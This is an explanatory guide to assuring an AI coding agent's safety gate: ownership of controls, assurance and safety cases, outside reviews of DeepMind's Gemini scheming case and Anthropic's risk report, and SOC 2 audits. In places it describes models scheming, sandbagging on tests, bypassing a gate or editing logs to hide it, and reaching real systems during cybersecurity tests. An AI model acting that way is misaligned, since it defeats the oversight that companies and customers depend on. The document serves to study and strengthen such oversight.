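Illinois imposes a duty to commission an audit, California is working out who may conduct one and how, and Virginia has so far ordered only a study. Illinois's publication rules go beyond the accord because published results can reach customers.

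The coalition compares AI auditors to the large accounting firms, which risk their reputations on every set of accounts they sign. It points out that Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. This is a serious argument for letting the company choose its auditor, because an auditor with many clients should be unwilling to risk losing them all to please one.

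In Gujarat, however, plants hired their own auditors, so an auditor gained from a reputation for leniency. Reputation encourages honesty when the people who depend on a report can find out that it was wrong and take their business elsewhere. Customers of a coding agent will notice a lost database, but they may never find out that a gate let two requests through if no serious harm followed. A register helps here if the state removes auditors whose work fails a repeat check, although Gujarat's regulator had a similar power and auditors still submitted false reports.

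### The case for fewer owners

One drawback of dividing the work is that knowledge can get lost in handovers. The engineer who built the gate may know that it stops recording requests when the disk is nearly full. Unless the people who keep the evidence know this too, they will assume that an afternoon with no recorded requests was safe. Something similar happened at PocketOS, where the founder owned the token and the hosting company knew what it could do. Combining what each knew would have prevented the deletion.

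Builders may also feel less responsible when somebody else checks their work. Suppose an engineer who expects no further review finds 90% of the faults in the gate and leaves 10%. A reviewer who finds half of the remaining faults would reduce this to 5%. But if the engineer relies on the reviewer and finds only 70%, together they leave 15%, which is worse than the engineer working alone.

The evidence from Gujarat is somewhat reassuring here. Accurate audits led the plants to take more care because the findings had consequences for them. The fictional company can aim for the same effect by sending every fault the assessor finds back to the engineers who caused it and counting those faults when it judges their work.

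The shortage of skilled outsiders is harder to fix. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that even California, where many AI companies are based, needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. An outsider who doesn't understand the gate may spend the whole visit checking that documents exist. The company's own engineers would find more faults in the same time, so they may be the better choice if the company only wants to improve its gate. Desai adds that smaller developers will go without assurance if it becomes too expensive for them.

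The internal auditors' own guidance partly supports blending roles. Chartered IIA's *Explained* says the model concerns roles, not company structure, and that the first two lines may be blended in some sectors. Conference slides from GLC Europe record complaints that the old version of the model was too rigid for smaller organisations, where one person often holds two roles.

These arguments are strongest against separating the people who build the gate from those who advise on it and monitor it, and a small company can reasonably combine those jobs. The arguments are weaker against separating the final judgement, because an assessor can learn most of what the engineer knows by interviewing the engineer, reading the design and starting from the engineer's tests. The assessor then adds tests that the engineer has not seen and reaches a conclusion that the engineer cannot change.

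A company with ten staff might let its engineers build and monitor the gate, give a colleague outside the team control of the log, and ask its largest customer to choose the assessor. This is less thorough than a full set of committees, but it still prevents an engineer from changing all three of the gate, the record of what it did and the assessor's conclusion about it.

### Owners for the coding agent

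The fictional company is large enough to divide the work more fully. Its engineers own the gate, since they know it best and must be able to change it quickly. A records team, with its own administrators, keeps the log and compares it with the target systems' records. A separate risk team uses the customer's list of approved work to decide which requests were authorised. The head of product accepts the remaining risk, because that person gains from keeping the agent in service and should answer for the choice.

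Someone must also be able to stop the agent, and the company should let anyone on duty in the three teams do so without asking permission. Each customer should be able to cut off the agent's access to that customer's own systems. The agent makes about 90 tool calls an hour, and roughly one of them requests a destructive change. Stopping the agent needlessly for an hour therefore delays a modest amount of work, whereas waiting an hour to stop it might result in the loss of a customer's database. The agent must not be able to block or reverse a stop.

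Restarting the agent calls for more caution, because the person most eager to restart it may have a deadline. Basu cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI's leaders dismissed internal safety warnings. Months later, the company's models began breaking into other organisations' systems. At the fictional company, the head of product and the risk team would have to agree before the agent restarts. If they cannot agree, the board committee decides.

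The outside assessor should not have the power to stop the agent. Deciding when to stop the agent is part of running the control, so an assessor with that power would later have to judge their own decisions. An assessor who finds something urgent should instead be able to call the risk team at any hour, and the board committee if the risk team does nothing.

| Task | Owner | Who must not do it |
|---|---|---|
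| Build the gate and change its rules | Gate engineers | The agent or the outside assessor |
| Keep the log and compare it with the target systems' records | Records team | The agent or the gate engineers |
| Decide which requests were authorised | Risk team | The agent or the gate engineers |
| Accept the remaining risk and keep the agent in service | Head of product | The outside assessor |
| Choose and pay the outside assessor | Board committee | The head of product or the gate engineers |
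| Judge whether the evidence supports the claim made to customers | Outside assessor | Anyone who designed or runs the gate |
| Repeat a random 20% of the assessor's checks | A second outside assessor | The first assessor |
| Stop the agent | Anyone on duty in the three teams, or a customer on its own systems | The outside assessor |
| Restart the agent | Head of product and risk team together, or the board committee if they disagree | The agent, or the head of product alone |

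## Arguing the case and having outsiders review it

The fictional company now has test results, a log and records from the target systems, each with an owner. A customer who received all of these would still have to work out what conclusions they support together. The company can explain this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. A safety case is one kind of assurance case.

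*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists the assurance case as the last of eight steps in building critical systems such as autopilots. Engineers first describe the system's surroundings, decide what it should do, look for hazards, and set safety requirements, checking that these cover every hazard. They then specify how the system will work, build it, and verify that it meets the requirements. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure in verification. The failures came from requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard, as in the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor. The gate's worst flaw may likewise be a rule that nobody thought of, and the company should write its case so that readers can notice the gap.

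### The parts of a usable claim

To make a safety claim testable, the company has to specify a system, a property, a setting, a bound and a period. "The gate is safe" is untestable because it leaves open what the gate protects, against what and for how long. The company might instead write: "Next quarter, with version 12 of the gate in place, fewer than one in ten of the unauthorised destructive changes that the coding agent attempts on the customer's listed systems will take effect."

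| Part | In this claim | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The coding agent with version 12 of the gate | The company loosens a rule and keeps quoting the old results |
| Property | Unauthorised destructive changes do not take effect | A customer assumes that the gate also prevents leaks |
| Setting | The customer's listed systems | A customer connects the agent to a database that the gate does not cover |
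| Bound | Fewer than one in ten attempts | A customer reads "stops" as "always stops" |
| Period | Next quarter | A salesperson uses the claim two years later |

The same software can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but not software, which it considers only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

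Small changes in wording can decide whether a claim is true. If the three changes that bypassed the gate last quarter were unauthorised, 12% of all unauthorised attempts took effect, compared with 5% of those the gate received. The claim above would then have been false, though it would have been true if it covered only requests "received by the gate". The company has to close the bypass before it can honestly make the stronger claim. Even then, a limit of one in ten would allow about four unauthorised changes a quarter, which a customer might accept only if every deletion is reversible for 48 hours.

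### Claims, arguments and evidence

Evidence is something people can inspect, such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports a claim. Two common notations, Goal Structuring Notation and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), show the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims branching below it, and the evidence at the bottom.

Suppose the gate misses 15 of 300 planted requests. This result supports the claim that its miss rate is below 10% only if the planted requests resemble real ones and the company tested the version it will use. The argument has to state both conditions so that a reader can challenge them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published AI example that goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

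CAE has standard kinds of argument step. A decomposition splits a claim into smaller ones. A substitution replaces a claim about one thing, such as the live system, with a claim about another, such as a test copy. A concretion gives a vague term a precise meaning. Each step needs a side-claim, or warrant, that justifies it.

The August paper by Barrett and colleagues illustrates decomposition with numbers in a draft safety case for the fictional RobotCorp. The draft allows a 1 in 10,000 chance that RobotCorp's coding agent will cause unacceptable harm over three months. It defines unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. Half the allowance, 1 in 20,000, covers harm involving human malice. The other half covers the agent's mistakes and its scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that RobotCorp does not intend, at 1 in 40,000 each.

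The side-claim is that every harmful scenario belongs to exactly one branch, since otherwise the amounts would not add up properly. The draft records a doubt about this because nobody has tried the rule on scenarios with several causes. Setting out the numbers also shows that one calculation is unfinished. The 1 in 40,000 for scheming has to cover both harm through the robots' software and harm the agent does directly to RobotCorp's own systems, but the draft currently assigns the full amount to the robots' software.

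### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby call their stricter version of this method Assurance 2.0. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. People examine the case in three ways.

They begin with the positive argument, checking that it is valid (the main claim follows if everything supporting it is true) and sound (each step is also justified well enough to accept). They then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. One way to find them is to write a counter-case, an argument that the evidence does not justify the conclusion. Finally, they state which doubts remain, how much risk these carry and why someone has accepted that risk.

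Assurance 2.0 also proposes weighing evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose an assessor checks 50 of the gate's 1,942 approvals and finds nothing wrong. This result is certain if there were no misses and about 95% likely if there were two, a ratio of only 1.05, so it is very weak evidence that there were none. By contrast, 15 misses in 300 planted requests would be about 150 times as likely with a true miss rate of 5% as with one of 10%.

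Real evidence is seldom so tidy. When Barrett and colleagues tried this method in their April review of Google DeepMind's safety case, they gave their judgements in words because numbers would have been too subjective. The two reviewers who did the work found the process useful, but not its results.

### A small case for the coding agent

The company's case could have two branches. The first is "the gate stops unauthorised changes":

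- Every destructive change has to pass through the gate. The evidence is a list of the agent's credentials and a match between the gate's log and the target systems' logs.
- The gate refuses more than nine in ten unauthorised requests. The evidence is the 300 planted requests.
- The gate refuses everything when it breaks. The evidence is a test in which engineers crash it on purpose.

The second branch is "the evidence can be trusted":

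- Nobody has altered the log. The evidence is the hash tree and its published roots.
- The log is complete. The evidence is again the match with the target systems' logs.
- The labels are right. The evidence is the customer's list of approved work and the second assessor's check of 20% of the labels.
- Nobody who judged the evidence designed or runs the gate. The evidence is the contracts and access records.

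A defeater can damage one branch and leave the other standing.

| Reason for doubt | The gate stops unauthorised changes | The evidence can be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| A script can delete files without passing through the gate | Damaged | Intact, because the target systems still record the deletion |
| The gate allows every request when it crashes | Damaged | Intact |
| The planted requests were easier to detect than real ones | Damaged | Intact, because the results are genuine but prove less |
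| An engineer relabelled two misses as authorised | Intact | Damaged |
| The company published no roots for a week | Intact | Damaged |
| The assessor is paid more for a favourable report | Intact | Damaged |
| The agent can edit the gate's rules and its tests | Damaged | Damaged |
| The agent can edit the target systems' logs | Damaged | Damaged |

If only the evidence branch is damaged, the gate may still work as well as before, so the company can keep the agent running while it repairs its records. The customer should rely on the gate less until the repairs are done. If only the gate branch is damaged, the customer has trustworthy evidence that the gate works poorly. The company should then restrict the agent at once, because better records would not protect anyone's data.

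The last row is easy to miss because the match between the logs supports a claim in each branch. If the agent could edit the target systems' logs, it could hide both a bypass and the gap in the record.

Small doubts also add up. If the company were 95% sure of each of the seven smaller claims, and the doubts were independent, it would be only about 70% sure that all seven were true.

The case might acknowledge that some doubt remains because the planted requests came from people who knew the gate, so a determined attacker may do better than they did. The head of product accepts this risk because a 48-hour delay makes deletions reversible. If anyone removes the delay, the case no longer holds.

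### Safety cases reach AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed. The idea caught on in AI in 2024, when Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues proposed it, both citing its record in those industries. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic that year, and its researchers have since published partial examples. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety frameworks both mention safety cases.

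Writers on AI often sort these arguments by the reason for expecting no harm. In an inability argument, the reason is that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. In a control argument, the reason is that safeguards would stop the model, and in an alignment argument, that the model would not try. The case for the coding agent is a control argument.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think the AI proposals use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired, whereas the AI proposals concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is fit to fly because of careful decisions throughout its design, and getting through testing without a crash is only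 part of the argument.

A safety case can help prevent harm if engineers write it as they design the product, because they can respond to a weak step in the argument by changing the design. A case written after the design is finished can help outsiders decide whether to trust the product, but comes too late to change much about it. At the fictional company, trying to write "every destructive change has to pass through the gate" in the first week would have led someone to look for routes around it.

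A more basic objection, which Feakins and colleagues attribute to Greenblatt, is that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should collect evidence instead. People who have to argue that a product is safe tend to look for reasons to say so. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They accept that a badly done one becomes "paper safety", a formality that approves what the company had already decided, as happened with the RAF's Nimrod aircraft.

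The older industries also knew more about how their systems worked and where they would be used. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their method is hard to apply to general-purpose AI models, because developers do not know where customers will use a model and nobody understands in detail how it works. They note that engineers who cannot be sure of a component usually add another to compensate. One example is a guard that checks the first component's actions, as the gate does.

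### DeepMind's case and its reviewers

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming by its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model (one with goals its developer did not intend) would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people oversee it. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these. If both claims are true, Gemini could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

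In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues published an outside review. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from public documents.

Much of the reviewers' criticism concerns missing parts of the claim. DeepMind's case did not define "severe harm", and another DeepMind paper left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether the system was the model alone or also included its tools, memory and safeguards. The setting, "internal deployment", could have meant DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The strength of the claim also varied,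 from "almost certainly incapable" in the summary to "could not" in the diagram of the argument.

The reviewers therefore drew up their own model of the system, with 11 components, including the permissions, the monitors, the logs and the people who approve actions. DeepMind's tests had examined only one component, the language model. The other components could supply what the language model lacked. For example, a user might paste details of the company's security into a prompt, so the language model would not need to discover them.

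The reviewers also cited the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital disasters as counter-examples to DeepMind's claim about stealth. DeepMind had inferred the need for great stealth from the premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. The two disasters are evidence against that premise, even though they were accidents and DeepMind's argument concerned scheming. If normal checks can let through an honest mistake on that scale, a scheming model might only need to submit a change that looks like an honest mistake.

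The tests provided weaker evidence than one would expect from their number. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. Only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful evidence. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

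Some of the objections are weaker than others. One of the reviewers, Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, and several objections are that DeepMind did not follow CAE's rules. The reviewers also judged the document as if DeepMind had relied on it to approve the model, though they could not establish whether DeepMind wrote it for that purpose or as research. They describe it as unusually open about its weaknesses and say its gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

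Their recommendations would make the next review easier. Developers should state which decision a case supports, describe the system and its surroundings, share their list of hazards and explain what would invalidate the case. If they have to keep evidence secret, they should disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Ideally, reviewers could run tests themselves and read the logs.

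Reviewers should try to show that the system is unsafe, to counter the bias of those who wrote the case. They should also list the risks themselves before reading the developer's list, so that it does not limit what they think of. With closer contact, the six reviewers could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing descriptions instead of writing their own.

The review helped outsiders by showing how little the case establishes about Gemini in real use. It could do little to prevent harm from that model because it appeared 11 months after the case, which DeepMind had expected to hold for immediate successors for about four months. The review's analysis of how a model could cause harm may be more useful for future designs. It includes precursor pathways, in which one model weakens safeguards that a later one exploits.

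### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has had much closer access to a developer. It reviewed two parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The part on misalignment makes eight main claims and combines the kinds of argument described above. For example, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that safeguards are likely to mitigate certain catastrophic harms. It also claims that the threat modelling is sufficient, which is an obvious place for reviewers to look for a missing hazard.

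In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe it as fairly lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had far more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. That review covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research too quickly for people to manage.

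| Review | What the reviewers saw | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case, April 2026 | Public documents | Comment on a draft |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report | Veto it or remove any part |
| Anthropic on automated research, November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data | Remove non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

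In November METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But it disagreed about how close the danger was, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is useful because an early warning is supposed to give a developer time to prepare stronger safeguards before the risk is high, and a developer that notices the warning late loses some of that time.

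Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the second review, explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a question where experts with all the evidence were unsure.

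Anthropic had more power over the text in October than in November, but used less of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing and that its feedback led to only minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. But a right of veto weakens even a published review, because readers would probably never learn of a review that was vetoed. The November terms are better in this respect, since METR could tell readers when something was missing.

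Preparing evidence for METR produced the clearest safety benefit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had reached real systems, and found three. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had its model Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

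Expecting an outside reader led Anthropic to find an incident that its own search had missed, and the company notified everyone affected. The discovery came seven months late, so it did not prevent the original intrusion. The case also shows why a developer should assemble its evidence as if for an outsider, even when none has asked for it.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The stated aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about Anthropic's systems and what the company understands.

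### A case without understanding

The trial that produced RobotCorp's draft began with the question of whether a customer could reuse DeepMind's safety case. RobotCorp's agent would be based on the same model, Gemini 2.5, and its robots work beside people. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played both the safety experts who write a case and the managers who rely on it, with support from two others.

DeepMind's case was of little use to them. It assumed Google's oversight, which customers do not get with the model. Its threshold for harm, as the reviewers had understood it, was $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. It also had unanswered defeaters. Barrett and colleagues conclude that developers should supply a case written for customers, stating the conditions under which the model is safe to use, as component makers do in other safety-critical industries.

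The team therefore wrote a control argument, and writing it changed the system. DeepMind's case had assumed that oversight works as well on an AI model as on an employee. The team dropped this assumption because no measurement could prove it wrong. They instead required RobotCorp's checks to catch a set share of bad changes planted by an opponent who codes at least as well as the company's best reviewer and knows how the reviews work. This resolved four of the ten known objections to the oversight argument, all of which depended on human reviewers outperforming the agent.

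They also added physical limits on the robots that no software can override, and a procedure for withdrawing all of an agent's code if the agent is caught scheming. They still could not justify using the agent, because most of the evidence did not exist yet. Instead, they considered whether RobotCorp should keep paying to develop the controls. In this trial, writing the case helped more with prevention than with persuading outsiders, who would have had few results to examine.

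The trial's other main finding is that a good safety case is necessary but not sufficient to show that anyone understands the system. In the past, it was hard to write a good case without learning how the system worked, but haste and AI-written documents have weakened the connection between writing a case and understanding the system. RobotCorp's rule against counting the agent's own output as evidence does not solve this, because a manager can also fail to understand a case that people wrote.

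Barrett and colleagues propose that the manager making the decision should write a personal statement of understanding. It covers the system, the safety argument, the decision itself and why the company is considering this decision rather than another. The manager should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effect of a change, challenge it and revise it. Managers may rely on experts for parts they cannot follow, but must say so and justify that trust. They also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it.

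In the first proposed test, a manager explains the argument to a colleague without help, and the colleague must then be able to repeat it. In the second, an expert changes one fact, and the manager writes down a prediction before hearing the answer. In the third, someone plants an error in the case to see whether the manager finds it.

The team designed these tests but did not run them, so nobody yet knows whether the tests distinguish managers who understand a case from those who have only read it. The people who developed the method also took part in judging it. Still, when the four wrote their own statements, they discovered gaps in their understanding of a case they had just spent weeks building.

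The fictional company could try the tests on its head of product, who accepts the remaining risk. It could first ask which claims would fail if the log had stopped for an afternoon. The head of product should answer that the record would no longer be complete, though the gate might have worked perfectly. It could then ask what would happen to the case if the gate missed 45 of 300 planted requests. That is 15%, so the company would have to withdraw the main claim, however good the records were. For the planted error, someone could replace "attempts on the customer's listed systems" with "sends to the gate". A manager who understands the case should notice that this leaves out every change that bypasses the gate.

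## Commissioning an outside examination

The fictional company has written its assurance case, and its board committee must now hire an outside assessor to judge it. Software companies usually buy a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) examination, in which an independent accountant tests the company's controls over its information systems and writes an opinion on them. According to *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*, a sales page from the compliance firm Nexurion, most corporate buyers request this report before they sign a contract. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the rules for the examination.

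SOC 2 predates AI agents, so the committee also has to consider newer examinations in which the assessor attacks the agent.

### From management's statement to the accountant's opinion

Much of the work comes before any testing. According to the contents list of the AICPA's SOC 2 guide, as reproduced by the bookseller World of Books, an accountant must complete several steps before accepting the job. These include confirming their own independence and their team's competence, and deciding whether management is likely to have a reasonable basis for what it will claim. The fictional company would have failed this last check at first, because nobody had worked out which of the 2,000 requests were authorised. A company therefore has to examine itself before hiring an outside examiner. This preparation can improve safety directly, as when Anthropic found a missed incident while assembling records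 for METR.

Management describes the system in writing and signs an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls work. AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) combines these two documents with the accountant's report and a list of tests and results. The accountant gives an opinion on management's assertion, so the wording of that assertion determines what the accountant tests.

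The accountant measures the controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the categories these cover as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is always included, and the company chooses which others to add. The most relevant criteria for the gate concern who can reach data and who authorises changes to it. These criteria set no maximum number of misses for the gate. The accountant judges the controls partly against what the company has promised its customers, although the guide also tells accountants to assess whether those promises are appropriate.

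To test the gate, the accountant could ask an engineer how it works, watch it block a request, inspect entries in its log, or send it a request and see what happens. The engineer's answer is the weakest evidence because it comes from the person whose work is being examined.

When a control has not worked as described, the accountant records an exception, for example an approval that matches nothing on the customer's list of approved work. The accountant can still give a favourable opinion despite a few exceptions if they decide that the controls meet the criteria. The reports on ANS (2025), a British IT company, and the software company OneMeta both include management's response to the exceptions in a section of "other information" supplied by the company. The accountant's opinion does not cover that section, so readers have only the company's word that staff have fixed a fault.

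The opinion can take four forms. An unqualified opinion supports management's assertion, a qualified one supports it with a stated reservation, and an adverse one rejects it. The fourth is a disclaimer, in which the accountant declines to give an opinion because they cannot get enough evidence. AICPA's *Illustrative Service Auditor’s Report for a Type 2 Examination* provides wording for a disclaimer caused by a limit on the accountant's work. The fictional company might receive one if it refused to hand over the target systems' logs.

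Only certain people may use a finished SOC 2 report. The sample in Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report Example* (2026) limits use to the company, its current and prospective customers, business partners exposed to the system's risks, the professionals who serve them, and regulators. These readers should rely on the report only if they understand the service and the criteria. A company that wants a report it can share with the public can buy a SOC 3 report. AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 3® Report* (2023) includes management's assertion and the accountant's report but omits the tests and results, so the public can't see how the accountant reached the conclusion.

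### Type 1 and Type 2

A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers operating effectiveness, meaning whether the controls worked as designed over a period. An accountant doing a Type 1 examination of the gate on 30 September might read its rules and conclude that they would stop unauthorised changes. That report would still be correct if the gate crashed on 1 October and let everything through for a month.

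Type 2 reports can cover periods of very different lengths. OneMeta's covers August to October 2024, and ANS's covers the twelve months to 31 July 2025. A full year gives the accountant more chances to find a lapse, but the evidence is older when it reaches the customer. ANS's management signed its assertion on 13 October 2025, ten weeks after the period ended and more than 14 months after it began. If the fictional company revised its gate every week, a twelve-month report would cover about 50 versions, and the company would have replaced all of them by the time the customer read it.

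Nexurion advises many companies to go straight to Type 2, and a customer learns more from a Type 2 report. But for a company's own safety work, a Type 1 review before launch may be more useful because the engineers can still change the design, as they can with an early safety case.

### What the accountant takes on trust

A SOC 2 examination depends heavily on management's cooperation, even though the accountant is supposed to be sceptical. Management writes the description, signs the assertion, gives the accountant further written statements and supplies most of the records. TrustCloud, which sells compliance software, says companies occasionally give accountants false information or withhold information. It says management's signature on the assertion protects the accountant, who can then say that the conclusion followed from the documents supplied.

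Suppose an engineer exports the gate's approvals for the accountant and removes the two unauthorised ones. The remaining list has 1,940 entries, and an accountant who checked them all would find nothing wrong. The accountant can guard against this by taking the log directly from the system that stores it, checking it against the roots the company has already published, and comparing it with the target systems' records. These checks need some technical skill and take longer than accepting a spreadsheet. The Journal of Accountancy reports that accountants fear a push for high-volume SOC work may harm the work's quality and objectivity.

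The AICPA is revising its rules for attestation work, which includes SOC 2. In February, AICPA (2026) announced that it would seek comments on a broad update. The drafts include stronger provisions on evidence and risk assessment, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), but no final standard existed as of 22 August 2026. The AICPA also announced a new standard on accountants' responsibilities for fraud that August, but it covers audits of financial statements (AICPA, *Audit & Assurance*).

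### What the scope leaves out

A SOC 2 report covers a named system and can leave out important things. Many companies rent their servers, and the "carve-out method" allows the report to exclude the hosting company's controls. It can also be based on the assumption that customers will take certain precautions. AICPA's *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination* provides model wording for a report with both features. In Bright Defense's sample, the accountant's favourable opinion depends on the supplier's and the customers' controls having worked as expected.

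These exclusions are reasonable, since the accountant can't inspect every supplier and customer. But they could exclude an entire case like PocketOS, where the agent found a customer's token and sent a deletion command to a hosting company. If the agent's developer had a SOC 2 report that left out the hosting company and assumed that customers would restrict their tokens, a favourable opinion could still have been correct when the database was deleted. The relevant warning would have been in the report's list of customer duties, which the customer might not have read.

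The fictional company could similarly describe its system as "the gate and the requests it receives", which would exclude the three changes that bypassed the gate. The description would contain nothing false, and customers could detect the omission only by asking which routes to their data it leaves out.

### What a sample of 60 can show

An accountant rarely checks every event in a period. Suppose the accountant draws 60 of the gate's 1,942 approvals at random and compares each with the customer's list of approved work. Two of the 1,942 were unauthorised. The chance that the sample leaves out one of them is 1,882 in 1,942, and the chance that it then leaves out the other is 1,881 in 1,941. The chance of missing both is therefore:

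(1,882 ÷ 1,942) × (1,881 ÷ 1,941) ≈ 0.94

The accountant has only about a 6% chance of seeing either of the two approvals. For a sample of *n* of the 1,942 approvals, the chance of missing both is (1,942 − *n*)(1,941 − *n*) ÷ (1,942 × 1,941). The sample has to reach 1,508 before this chance falls to 5%. At ten minutes per approval, checking that many would take about 251 hours.

| Approvals checked | Chance of finding at least one of the two | Hours of work |
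|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6% | 10 |
| 300 | 29% | 50 |
| 971 | 75% | 162 |
| 1,508 | 95% | 251 |
| 1,942 | 100% | 324 |

The sample of 60 still has some value. By the rule of three, finding no exceptions suggests that fewer than about 5% of the approvals were wrong. That is often good enough for a routine control, such as a rule that a second engineer reads each code change. If the second engineer forgets one time in 30, most of the unread changes will be harmless, and other checks will stop some of the rest.

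The same result is much weaker evidence that the gate works. Five per cent of the approvals would be more than 90 unauthorised changes, but only 40 unauthorised requests arrived in the whole quarter. A gate that approved all 40 would still have about a 28% chance of passing the accountant's test with no exceptions.

In the rare case where the sample included a wrong approval, it would also produce a misleading estimate. Extrapolating from one exception in 60 would give about 32 wrong approvals among the 1,942, 16 times the true number. Random sampling also gives every approval the same chance of selection, so the accountant is as likely to check the deletion of a temporary file as that of a customer's main database. Checking every change above a certain size would focus the effort where the harm could be greatest.

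The accountant can do better by reading all 58 refusals instead of the sample. Either would take about ten hours, but reading the refusals would expose the useless gate immediately because every refusal would be wrong.

The accountant could find the two misses by using software to compare all the approvals with the customer's list. This takes seconds if both records are in a suitable form, and leaves the accountant free to investigate the mismatches. The comparison should start from the 1,945 changes in the target systems' logs, so that it also finds the three that bypassed the gate. It would still miss an unauthorised change if the customer's list were vague enough to seem to permit that change, as a list that simply allows "database maintenance" might be.

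When only a small number of checks is possible, planted tests are much more likely to expose a failure than a sample of approvals. If the gate misses 5% of unauthorised requests, sending it 60 of them has about a 95% chance of exposing at least one miss. A sample of 60 approvals has a 6% chance, because only about one approval in a thousand was a failure. But planted tests cover only the attempts that the tester thought of, so an examination of the gate also needs a full comparison to show what happened to the customer's data.

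Comparing all the records and testing the gate with planted requests cannot, even together, rule out a rare disaster. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the gate will allow a deletion that ruins a customer. In 19 years out of 20, no such deletion will happen, and a full comparison of the records will correctly show this. Even a clean record on 300 planted requests would be consistent with a miss rate of almost 1%. For harm this rare, the customer needs evidence about the design: that the gate is simple enough to understand, that the agent holds no other credentials, and that every deletion can be reversed for 48 hours. An accountant with technical help can examine each of these before any disaster happens.

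### AI in the SOC 2 criteria

SOC 2 currently has no criteria specific to AI. The last revision, in 2022, left the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022) and updated only the "points of focus", which suggest what a company might consider in meeting each criterion. An accountant can already test controls over an agent under the general security criteria, but is not required to ask whether a stranger can steer the agent with planted instructions.

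The AICPA proposed a larger revision in October 2026. According to Umesh, the draft merges overlapping criteria, removes unnecessary ones and adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (planting bad examples in a model's training data) and the risks of automated decisions. The points on model monitoring and prompt manipulation are most relevant to the coding agent. In an announcement for a training session, KPMG says it expects criteria written specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3.

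The added points of focus may have less effect than the list suggests. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the existing criteria, a company's controls need not address every point of focus as long as they materially meet the criteria. If the same rule applies to the new points, a developer could decide that a general access control adequately covers prompt manipulation, and an accountant could agree. A customer should therefore check the report for a test of prompt manipulation, since the opinion alone won't show whether the accountant performed one.

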